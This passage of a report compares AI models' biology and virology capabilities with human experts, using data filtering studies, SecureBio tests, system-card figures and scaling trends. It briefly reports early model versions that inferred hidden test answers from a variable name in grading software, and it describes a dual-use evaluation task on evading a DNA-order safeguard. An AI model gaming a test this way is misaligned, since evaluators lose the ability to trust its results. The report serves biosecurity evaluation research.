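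These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim, at least for models of this size, because the models had almost the same general score but very different biology scores. They support the weak claim, because the unfiltered model learned a fair amount of threat-related biology from ordinary web text and scientific material. They also help explain the puzzle from 2024. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the difference in biology came from what the text contained. General skill and a large training run were not enough to produce the missing knowledge.

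O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better on precise scientific facts than on habits such as rudeness, because the facts come from a small subset of documents while the habits are spread across much more of the text. If so, a filter should reduce biology recall more than the general skills of reading a protocol or analysing a table.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They scored documents with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and drew on a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. The filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so the result is not about biology alone. The paper gives the model's size only as "medium". Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions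 from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's margin above chance. Performance on general knowledge, natural science, code, prose and mathematics did not drop significantly.

The unfiltered model was barely above chance, so there was little to remove. The main side effect of stricter filters was weaker performance in harmless chemistry and biology. The strong claim is most plausible here. A developer can apparently remove threat-related biology from a model while keeping it good at law or programming. Doing so while keeping it excellent at biology would be harder, and neither experiment tested a model anywhere near that level.

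### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model may still be able to use facts it never learned if the prompt supplies them. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They gave the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt.

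Filtering had therefore removed facts but left the ability to read and apply them. This partly restores the strong claim, since a model with web search can look up some of what its training lacked. But O'Brien and colleagues had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer easily given the abstract. A filtered model that does well on them has shown reading comprehension, but it might still be unable to diagnose a failed experiment, where no single passage contains the answer.

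### What happens as the models grow

A model of 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a more capable one might fill the gaps by itself. The 2026 follow-ups address this by training series of models and tracking the trend. None used a larger model than *Deep Ignorance* did, and Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond seven billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. They compared document filtering with token filtering. Document filtering keeps or removes whole documents, so a news article with one medical paragraph is either dropped entirely or kept with that paragraph included. Token filtering hides only the medical words and phrases.

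To measure the damage, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one-thirtieth of the computation to match the document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth to match the token-filtered model. This gap grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while token filtering reduced biology scores only slightly and did not lower scores in other sciences. Medicine and biology overlap heavily, so this is evidence against the idea that skills in neighbouring subjects must rise or fall together.

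Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied virology, among other subjects, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, directs most of what a model learns from virology papers into a separate group of artificial neurons, which the developer can delete after training. Across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting these neurons worked about as well as training an ordinary model with the virology text filtered out.

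The results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means the altered model predicts virology text only as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through its training. The ratio for virology was lower for larger models, so they lost a bigger share of what they would otherwise have learned about the subject. General performance stayed close to that of the unfiltered model.

Roland and colleagues add that, even without the virology training, the larger models were better at virology text in absolute terms than the smaller ones. This caveat matters more for an early warning than the trend does. This caveat and the trend can both hold because the training runs differ so much in size. From the smallest model to the largest, the parameters and the text each grow about a hundredfold, so computation grows about 10,000-fold. If the ratio fell from 0.5 to 0.1 over that range (invented numbers), a tenth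 of the largest run would still be about a thousand times the entire smallest run.

Filtering seems to lower a model's biology skill at a given level of general capability, but not to stop that skill from rising with general capability. This partly supports the strong claim, though the support may be weak, because predicting the next word of a virology paper also takes grammar, statistics and ordinary cell biology, which larger models handle better. A practical virology exam might show a much smaller rise, or none, but Roland and colleagues did not measure performance on real tasks.

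The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a handful found by search. *DETER* (2026) tested a related method on medical knowledge in models of up to about one billion parameters, and cautions that its trends may not hold for larger models or for hazardous capabilities. So the strong claim has failed in small models but remains open for the largest ones.

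The correlation across companies depends partly on which developers filter their training data. If one developer removes hazardous biology and another doesn't, two models with the same general score could differ widely in biology, and an alarm based on general capability would overestimate the filtered model's biology skill. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of the open-weight model it released in 2025. Most developers disclose little about such filtering. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could certainly filter, but "who knows if they do it".

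### Adding biology training

The opposite experiment is to train a general model on more biology and see whether its biology score rises above the predicted level. Specialised biological models, such as protein design tools, are a separate case. They learn from different data, mainly sequences and structures, and general capability scores for chatbots don't apply to them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral sequences from one such model's training data increased its errors on viral proteins and barely changed its errors on other proteins.

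OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a language model for drug discovery and other biological research, in April 2026. It opened the product to eligible organisations worldwide in September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The first version was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, the company's general model. According to OpenAI figures in The Decoder, it scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, against 0.732 for GPT-5.4. It was ahead on 6 of the 11 tasks in another set, LABBench2.

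The June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI built it by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, and found the two models comparable outside biology. GPT-5.5's scores are therefore a fair estimate of what general capability alone would give. Rosalind scored 9.2 points higher on TroubleshootingBench and 7.4 points higher on Labwork Bench, a private test about real laboratory protocols. The gains were smaller in medicinal chemistry (2.4 points) and genomics (1.2 points).

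The model scored 2.5 points lower than GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI explains that it did not specifically train the model on virology. The model also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA sequence design, but those differences are too small to mean much. Extra training can evidently raise a model's score above the expected level on tasks similar to the training. Here the gain did not extend to virology, although both tests involve working out why an experiment failed.

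Refusals could explain part of Rosalind-5.5's gain over GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and it does not explain how it counted GPT-5.5's refusals. But refusals should have lowered GPT-5.5's scores at least as much in virology, where it scored higher than Rosalind, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for the gain in troubleshooting. The scoring rule is a bigger uncertainty. On LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks, the system card gives Rosalind 63.4% and GPT-5.5 58.8%, a gap of 4.6 points. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*, a blog post, gives exact pass rates of 36.1% and 25.7%, a gap of 10.4 points. OpenAI also built and ran most of these tests, so the size of the advantage is provisional.

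The October version, GPT-Rosalind-6, can't add to this evidence, because it has GPT-6 Astra's weights and differs only in refusing less.

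## Comparing models with human experts

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored nine points higher than GPT-5.5 in laboratory troubleshooting, but that gap doesn't show how either model compares with a working scientist. That comparison requires an expert baseline, which depends a good deal on whom testers recruit and what they allow those experts to do.

### What makes a comparison fair

Liu and colleagues say that there is no consensus on the definition of "expert" and that other groups would score differently. For the agent tasks of ABC-Bench, they recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent experience in industry. They checked résumés and also required at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming, so a virologist who could not program would not have qualified.

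A virologist who has spent ten years on one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another. If everyone answered the same questions, most people would be outside their own field most of the time, and a model with broad but shallow knowledge would beat them easily. Matching the questions to each person's speciality removes much of that advantage, but it also means that each expert answers only part of the test and no two experts answer quite the same set of questions.

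Access to the internet matters for a similar reason. Without it, experts must rely on memory, where language models have an obvious advantage. Ho and Berg note that experts taking the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) could search the web. Liu and colleagues gave their participants up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. They banned AI assistance, took screenshots to enforce the ban, and compared the submissions with model-generated answers. If an expert secretly uses a chatbot, the human baseline rises because it includes some of the AI skill it is meant to help judge.

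Testers also have to decide which expert score to compare the model with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 virologists averaged 22.1% on the VCT and that the 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounds the 78th percentile to 31% and uses it as its threshold for a strong expert. A model that scored 25% would be "above expert level" if testers compared it with the average, but not if they used OpenAI's threshold.

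Claims such as "better than 94% of experts" don't require that choice, because they count how many experts a model outscores. In a group of 36, 94% is 34 people. The figure does not directly measure how many questions the model got right. Each expert answers only some of the questions, so the fair method is to compare the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered. If an expert gets 5 of 20 questions right and the model gets 9 of the same 20 right, the model has outscored that expert.

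Each of these small comparisons is noisy. An expert who would get 25% right in the long run could easily score 15% or 35% on 20 questions. In an extreme case, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert but one on a SecureBio test, and that expert had answered only two questions in their own field. SecureBio sensibly put the model in the 100th percentile anyway.

Scoring above every expert tested is also weaker evidence than scoring above every expert. If the 36 virologists were a random sample and all scored below a model, up to about 8% of virologists could score higher than the model, at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample was probably not random, since people who agree to take such a test may differ from those who decline.

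### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT has 322 questions, some with an image, about practical virology, such as how to grow viruses in cell cultures and what to suspect when an experiment fails. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

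Each question describes a laboratory situation and gives four to ten statements about it. A response earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, which helps explain the experts' low average of 22.1%. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time, so the experts could know the subject fairly well and still score this low.

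In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest of any model it had tested. GPT-5.5 was the second model to outscore every expert, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first from OpenAI.

SecureBio has built three related text-only tests. Mueller and Donoughe describe them as non-public, which makes it less likely that the answers have leaked into training data.

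The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard techniques a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which SecureBio sometimes calls a pathology test, resembles the VCT but concentrates on pathogens the panel considered especially worrying. World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge only a handful of specialists have. It requires written answers, which are graded using a rubric that lists what an answer must and must not contain.

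*When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a SecureBio post by Mueller and Donoughe, puts the expert score on World Class Bio at under 15%. The score is so low because the questions are narrow. The person who wrote a question presumably knows the answer, but a colleague from a neighbouring field may never have met the problem. A model that scores 60% has a breadth that no individual could match, though for any one question, someone may know more than the model does.

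OpenAI's next two flagship models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were tested on most of the same benchmarks. The figures for Sol come partly from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and partly from the Astra system card, which also gives SecureBio's results for Astra.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% |
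| Molecular biology | 56.2% | about 60% | – |
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 67.6% | 61.6% |

Astra has SecureBio's highest virology score so far, but it scored slightly below its predecessor on human pathogens and six points below it on World Class Bio. Differences of a few points are hard to interpret, because the same model can score differently from one report to the next. SecureBio's June report puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, which implies a score of around 59% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio measured 53.2% in April, which may be lower because it tested a pre-release version. These differences don't change the comparison with experts, since GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both outscored every expert on the VCT and Astra's 57.8% is higher still.

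Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's run of the VCT, two points below SecureBio's figure. Part of the gap comes from the two organisations treating refusals differently.

Other developers' models score in the same range. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. These figures do not cover Anthropic's and Google's newer flagships, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

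LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a leaderboard page, reports a higher score than any of these, 61.0% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, but there are good reasons not to rank it above Astra. The page describes the VCT as a text benchmark, whereas SecureBio reports separate results for the full set with images and for a text-only subset. A score obtained without the images is not comparable to one on the full set. Grok 4.1 is also the only model on the leaderboard, so there is no second score obtained under the same conditions.

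The dates also make xAI's 61.0% for Grok 4.1 hard to reconcile with SecureBio's results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came out on 7 April, when Grok 4.1 was already an older model. SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5 that same week, and its 52.0% was the highest score SecureBio had measured. Either SecureBio had not tested Grok 4.1, or Grok 4.1 did worse under SecureBio's settings. The 61.0% would be comparable if xAI published the number of questions, whether they included images, and the scoring rule.

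This kind of confusion is common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against a list of things that such reports should disclose. It found that developers sometimes report even the same benchmark differently, as with variations of the VCT. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one evaluation.

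Independent testers can run many companies' models under the same conditions. By mid-2025, Ho and Berg counted more than 30 models across several RAND analyses and five in a May 2024 evaluation by the UK's AI safety institute. But outside evaluations were less frequent than the companies' own, and some did not name the models. Ho and Berg would still trust outside evaluations more, because reporting a dangerous capability creates extra work and delay for the developer.

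### Where experts still lead

OpenAI also compares its models with experts on ProtocolQA, where the experts are still ahead. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Other parts of LAB-Bench cover cloning (the copying of DNA into cells), biological sequences and figures from papers. FutureHouse wanted to know whether AI systems could be useful research assistants. Ho and Berg say it did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous capabilities, and that the questions are more artificial and less challenging than the VCT's.

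Each ProtocolQA question contains a published laboratory procedure with a serious mistake planted in it and describes the disappointing result. The test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI made 108 of the questions harder by removing the answer options, then gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

The Astra system card compares the model with experts on this test and three others:

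| Test | Human comparison | Expert mark | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

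The expert mark in the first three rows is roughly the 80th percentile, meaning about four in five experts score no higher. Astra's 41.4% on ProtocolQA is therefore below the level of a strong scientist, though it may still be above that of an average one. GPT-5.5 scored 37.3%, so the two flagship models differ by about four questions out of 108.

Astra trails experts on ProtocolQA but, surprisingly, leads them on TroubleshootingBench, where the procedures are unpublished and the mistakes more subtle. Experts score nearly 18 points lower on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, while Astra scores 7 points higher. Scientists may recognise mistakes in common procedures because they have made them, and they have no such experience with someone else's private protocol. ProtocolQA's grading may also penalise sensible fixes that differ from the expected one. Both explanations are guesses, and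 the two groups of scientists were small.

The tacit knowledge test uses a tougher comparison. It has 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some have answers that only people who have tried the procedure would know, and others would require finding the right specialist and asking. OpenAI scores the experts' most common answer to each question, which gives a baseline of 80%. This is usually higher than a typical expert's score, because individual mistakes cancel out. Astra got 38 questions right and declined to answer 16 fully. If those 16 are left out rather than counted as correct, it scored 86% (38 of 44), which beats the experts' 80% provided the 16 were not much harder than the rest.

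Astra therefore scores far higher than two separate groups of experts, one on the VCT and one on TroubleshootingBench, so the virology result is unlikely to be a quirk of SecureBio's questions. ProtocolQA shows that the lead is uneven, even among tests that seem to measure the same skill.

### Comparing finished work on ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench scores finished work instead of answers to questions. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each of three tasks. Human experts spent 175 hours on the same tasks.

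In one task, participants design DNA fragments that a supplier could make and that join into a longer sequence. In another, they write code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. The dual-use task tests whether a model can work around a safeguard on DNA orders. No published method exists for this task, and Liu and colleagues keep the prompt private. Each task gives partial credit, up to a maximum score of 1.

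| Task | Experts | Expert mean | Lowest model mean | Highest model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Dual-use design | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Robot code | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged a perfect score on fragment design, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on robot code. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply documented methods at expert level but are weaker at conceptual leaps. This conclusion is plausible but depends mostly on a single task. Three of the eight models refused the dual-use task every time and a fourth refused it more than 90% of the time, so only four have usable scores on it.

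All eight models outperformed the median expert on every task they attempted, but the published averages and percentiles imply that the median expert scored roughly zero on fragment design. A model with a perfect score on that task was at the 92nd percentile, which means it beat 11 of the 12 experts, so one expert also had a perfect score. A model that averaged 0.76 also beat 11, but one that averaged 0.75 beat only 7, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. These five scores add up to about 4. The average across all 12 experts was 0.33, which also gives a total of about 4, so the other seven must have scored roughly zero.

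The median expert on this task therefore scored about zero, and any model that produced something usable would have done better. Like Liu and colleagues, we suspect that this result may reflect the test conditions more than the experts' knowledge of biology. A biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a purpose-built web tool, but the benchmark required a Python script. Liu and colleagues corrected simple typing errors in the experts' code but still counted mistakes in its logic. They also think participants would have done better with feedback after the first task, because some might then have spent more time checking their work.

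The results were closer on the dual-use task, where six of the 13 experts matched or beat Claude Sonnet 4, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat all 13. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that this comparison may be the most relevant of the three for biosecurity, because the task depended more on biological creativity and less on coding.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether good robot code works on a real robot. In June 2025 they gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of the robot's work surface. A human assistant told the model where the liquids were and loaded its scripts. If a script failed to start, the assistant pasted the error message back and asked for a correction, but gave no other help. In all three runs the robot assembled the DNA, and sequencing confirmed that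 the result was correct.

The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues suspect that it often failed to check its work in the simulator, whereas the real robot could not run until the errors were fixed. Three runs with one standard kit are too few to estimate a success rate, and the assistant had already set up the robot. But the experiment shows that the score on this task was not just an artefact of the simulation.

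### What a high score proves

When Ho and Berg reviewed the companies' reports in June 2025, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the published benchmarks were already saturated, meaning the leading models scored too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. In early 2023, models had scored below the expert baseline on most of these benchmarks.

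The VCT was the exception among the three most widely used sets, and models can still improve on it, since Astra gets more than 40% of the questions wrong. But comparison with human experts no longer separates the best models, because a model at 58% and a future one at 80% would both be in the 100th percentile. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench and the tacit knowledge questions may be close to saturation and is considering retiring both.

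Ho and Berg view a low score as reassuring and a high one as ambiguous, which follows from what the tests leave out. A model that can't answer questions a competent virologist would find routine is unlikely to be much help with harder work. But a real attempt to cause harm would involve many obstacles besides answering such questions. Benchmarks also present all the relevant facts in one place, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to notice a problem before they can ask about it.

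Skeptics also point to two physical obstacles that written tests barely measure: hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg quote virologists who point out that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. They also mention the counterargument that many people already have access to such laboratories. If so, a lack of knowledge may be holding some of them back, which would make a model's high score more worrying.

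There is also disagreement about how much expertise written questions cannot test. Donoughe reports that, in SecureBio's studies, scientists overestimated their own abilities, how much they agree with one another, and how hard it would be to put their knowledge into words. He concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He is summarising SecureBio's experience rather than a published result, and an organisation that writes tests of tacit knowledge might be expected to find that such tests are possible. If experts do agree less than they think, some of the tests' official answers may also be wrong.

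Ho and Berg accept part of this reply. They consider the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it is difficult and tests the practical knowledge that skeptics say models lack. They think a model that beats experts on it lends real credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, though they remain wary of inferring this from multiple-choice questions. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in 2025 when it adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer rule out the risk.

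Astra scores low on ProtocolQA by OpenAI's standard, but it would be unwise to take comfort from this, because the same model beats experts at diagnosing faults in unpublished procedures. A low score is reassuring only if the test measures a skill that a wrongdoer would need and the model has no other way to supply that skill. OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or further training might produce better results.

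### What experts can still measure

Usually, some experts write a benchmark's questions and others check the answers. Donoughe points out that this stops working once models outperform the best scientists, because nobody can write an answer key that is reliably better than the model. He proposes tasks that are too hard for people to do but whose answers people can check. Biology has many such tasks. For example, a model can predict the outcome of an experiment, and the laboratory result shows whether the prediction was right.

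OpenAI took this approach for Astra, using three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data and an existing test from the company Dyno Therapeutics. These tests assess whether a model can help experts with new biological designs, a higher level of danger than the troubleshooting tests cover. For each test, OpenAI set a threshold that would suggest a worrying level of skill. Where it tested two versions of Astra, the table gives the better result.

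| What the model predicts | Measure | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-delivery vehicle assemble | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | R² | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which virus–host pairings interact | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear in a laboratory population | Error (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |

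R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. Astra missed all four thresholds, and it scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the three tests that have a figure for Sol. So Astra still has a lot of room to improve at prediction, even though it outscores virologists on troubleshooting, and these tests could measure that improvement.

But it is unclear how the thresholds compare with human performance. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the mutation test it also used a simple statistical baseline as a guide. The experts gave their opinion on what score would matter but did not take the tests. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and expects to change them.

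Models can still be compared directly with people on some prediction tasks, such as a test Dyno supplied to Anthropic of predicting what a biological sequence does. According to *Section 2*, Claude Mythos Preview's average on that test beat the 75th percentile of leading American specialists in machine learning and biology. It was the first model to come close to the best of them, though they still did better.

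Tests with answers from the laboratory can also be flawed. OpenAI is retiring the protein-binding test on which GPT-5.5 scored close to zero. The test was meant to hide how many of the five candidates worked, but some early versions of a model inferred the number from a variable name in the test software that included the words "single true". OpenAI is also dropping its DNA design test, because the answers used for scoring came from another program's predictions, so a model could have raised its score by copying that program's mistakes.

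Experts can also question a model freely and judge its answers. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours with the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study the scientists knew of. It also misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until one of them pointed it out. Multiple-choice scores would not have revealed either behaviour. When SecureBio's experts later examined GPT-5.6 Sol, they thought it could help an expert with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. It is hard to infer a trend from such observations because the examiners, their questions and their standards change from one model to the next.

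The most important scientific work may be the hardest to test. Donoughe notes that a new theory or research direction can't be checked against a result straight away, and its value may take years to emerge. He also warns that measuring a model alone can mislead, because people and models increasingly do scientific work together. He wants researchers to study the pair as seriously as they study either one alone.

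## Checking whether the rise is smooth

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in virology but lower on World Class Bio. These mixed results could be noise, or they could mean that biology skill no longer keeps pace with general capability, which would make general scores less reliable as an early warning.

A rise is smooth if equal gains in general capability bring similar gains in biology, without jumps or reversals. Checking this requires comparing biology scores with general capability rather than with time, because general capability has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the highest value on its index has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Among models without that ability, it grew by 6 points a year. Biology scores that simply followed the index would also speed up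 on a chart against time, even though their relationship to general capability had not changed.

The gains should be similar but not identical, because benchmark scores follow S-shaped curves when Epoch AI plots them against the index. Gains shrink as a test nears saturation, even if models keep improving at the same pace. The curve is close to a straight line between scores of about 30% and 70%, where most of the virology scores below fall.

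### From o3 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, and its ECI value is 147.1. A year later GPT-5.5 got 52.0% in SecureBio's tests, with an ECI value of 158.7. The rate of gain is:

(52.0 − 43.8) ÷ (158.7 − 147.1) = 8.2 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 0.7 percentage points per ECI point

This number can't show whether the rise was smooth, because a straight line fits any two points. If virology skill had not changed for eleven months and then jumped eight points, the result would still be 0.7.

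The rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from 145.3 to 148.5 for o3 and from 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5. Taking opposite ends of the two intervals gives rates from 0.5 to 1.0. The index values also change when Epoch AI recalculates them. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 in the earlier edition, reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and 153.3 in the later edition.

### Thirteen models

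More models give a better test, so the table adds the scores published when the VCT came out in spring 2025, three whole-number scores for Claude models from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, and the later results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each have several index values, so the table uses those for the August 2024 and March 2025 versions, respectively. The last column shows how far each score lies from the straight line that best fits all thirteen.

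| Model | ECI | VCT score | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 129.1 | 18.8% | −1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 28.3% | −1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 30.8% | −4 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 35.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | 43% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 37.6% | 0 |
| o4-mini | 146.4 | 37.0% | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 40% | 0 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 43.8% | +3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 48% | +4 |
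| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 48.3% | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 52.0% | −1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | about 54% | −2 |

The line rises by 1.1 percentage points per ECI point, and the rank correlation is 0.96. Some of that correlation is due to release dates, as it would be for any set of models released over two years. Among the five models between 144 and 147.1 on the index, the rank correlation is only 0.3, though the uncertainty in their index values is about as large as the differences between them.

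No model is far above the line. The largest gap is six points, for Claude Opus 4.1, and most are three or less. If virology skill had jumped at some point, the models after the jump would sit well above a line fitted to the earlier ones. But a line fitted only to the nine models up to o3's index value predicts 56% for GPT-5.5 and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, four or five points above their actual scores. An S-curve fitted to the same nine models misses by more, about seven and nine points.

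The clearest departure from a smooth rise in these figures is a slowdown, which has several possible causes. If some of the test's official answers are wrong, the real ceiling is below 100% and scores should level off early. Recent gains on the index may owe more to coding and mathematics than to science. The scores also come from different testers, and o3 may have been unusually good at virology for its general level. Refusals don't explain GPT-5.5's result, since SecureBio saw none on this test. For early warning, a slowdown is the safer kind of error, because a warning based on the old trend would come too soon.

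The rate between successive OpenAI models varies widely. It is 1.1 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, then 1.4 to o1, 1.9 to o3, 0.7 to GPT-5.5 and about 0.8 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1.9 may not be a real jump, because Epoch AI's intervals allow anything from 1.1 to 5 for that step. Rates measured over short steps are too imprecise to be of much use.

Reasoning models are an obvious place to look for a sudden jump. But o1, which reasons at length, and GPT-4.5, which does not, are both close to the same trend line, and GPT-4.5 scored above the experts' average of 22.1% without long reasoning. Reasoning seems to have raised general capability and virology skill together.

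Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, covered a longer period, from November 2022 to April 2025, and ran every test ten times to reduce noise. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold, but it started very low, so the rise need not have been abrupt. For example, a fourfold rise from 10% to 40% would take about 27 ECI points at the line's rate, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. Justen tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, and matching those models with index values would provide a good second check on the table above.

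### Open-weight models

Meta and Reflection AI have each given SecureBio's tests to a range of open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone run them. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers models from 2025, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers thirteen newer ones. Both used only the VCT questions without images, so their scores don't belong in the table above. They also used different versions of the test, with 101 and 107 of these questions. Combining their scores into one series could therefore show a jump between 2025 and 2026 caused by the change in test rather than by better models.

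| Model | ECI | Text-only VCT | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 132.7 | 27.3% | 101 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 139.6 | 40.7% | 101 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 142.9 | 25.7% | 101 |
| Inkling | 148.7 | 55.5% | 107 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 52.0% | 107 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 50.5% | 107 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 56.4% | 107 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 50.5% | 107 |

(The first three index values are from Epoch AI's earlier edition.)

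Qwen3-Coder scored about ten points higher than Llama 4 Maverick on the index, and their intervals do not overlap, but it did no better in virology. It also scored slightly lower on Meta's runs of the molecular biology test (38.5% against 41.8%) and the human pathogen test (33.2% against 39.4%). Alibaba built Qwen3-Coder for programming, which probably explains why it is weaker in biology than its general score would suggest. gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower than Qwen3-Coder on the index but 15 points higher in virology, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss-120b's training text.

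Among the five newer models, virology scores don't rise with the index. Kimi K3 has the highest index value but ties for the lowest virology score. However, all five are among the six best of Reflection AI's thirteen models in virology, and choosing models by their virology score tends to hide a correlation. Because the test has only 107 questions, each score also has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. On World Class Bio, scores do rise with the index. Nemotron 3 Ultra (143.1 on the index) scored 37.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2%, Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) 43.4% and Kimi K3 47.9%. But scores rose by less than one percentage point over the first six index points and by more than four over the last one, which doesn't fit "similar gains" well unless the scores are very noisy.

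### All-or-nothing scoring

Because the VCT gives no credit for a partly correct answer, it can turn steady improvement into something that looks sudden. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another. On a question with k statements:

question score = pᵏ

| Accuracy per statement | 4 statements | 6 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
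| 70% | 24% | 12% | 3% |
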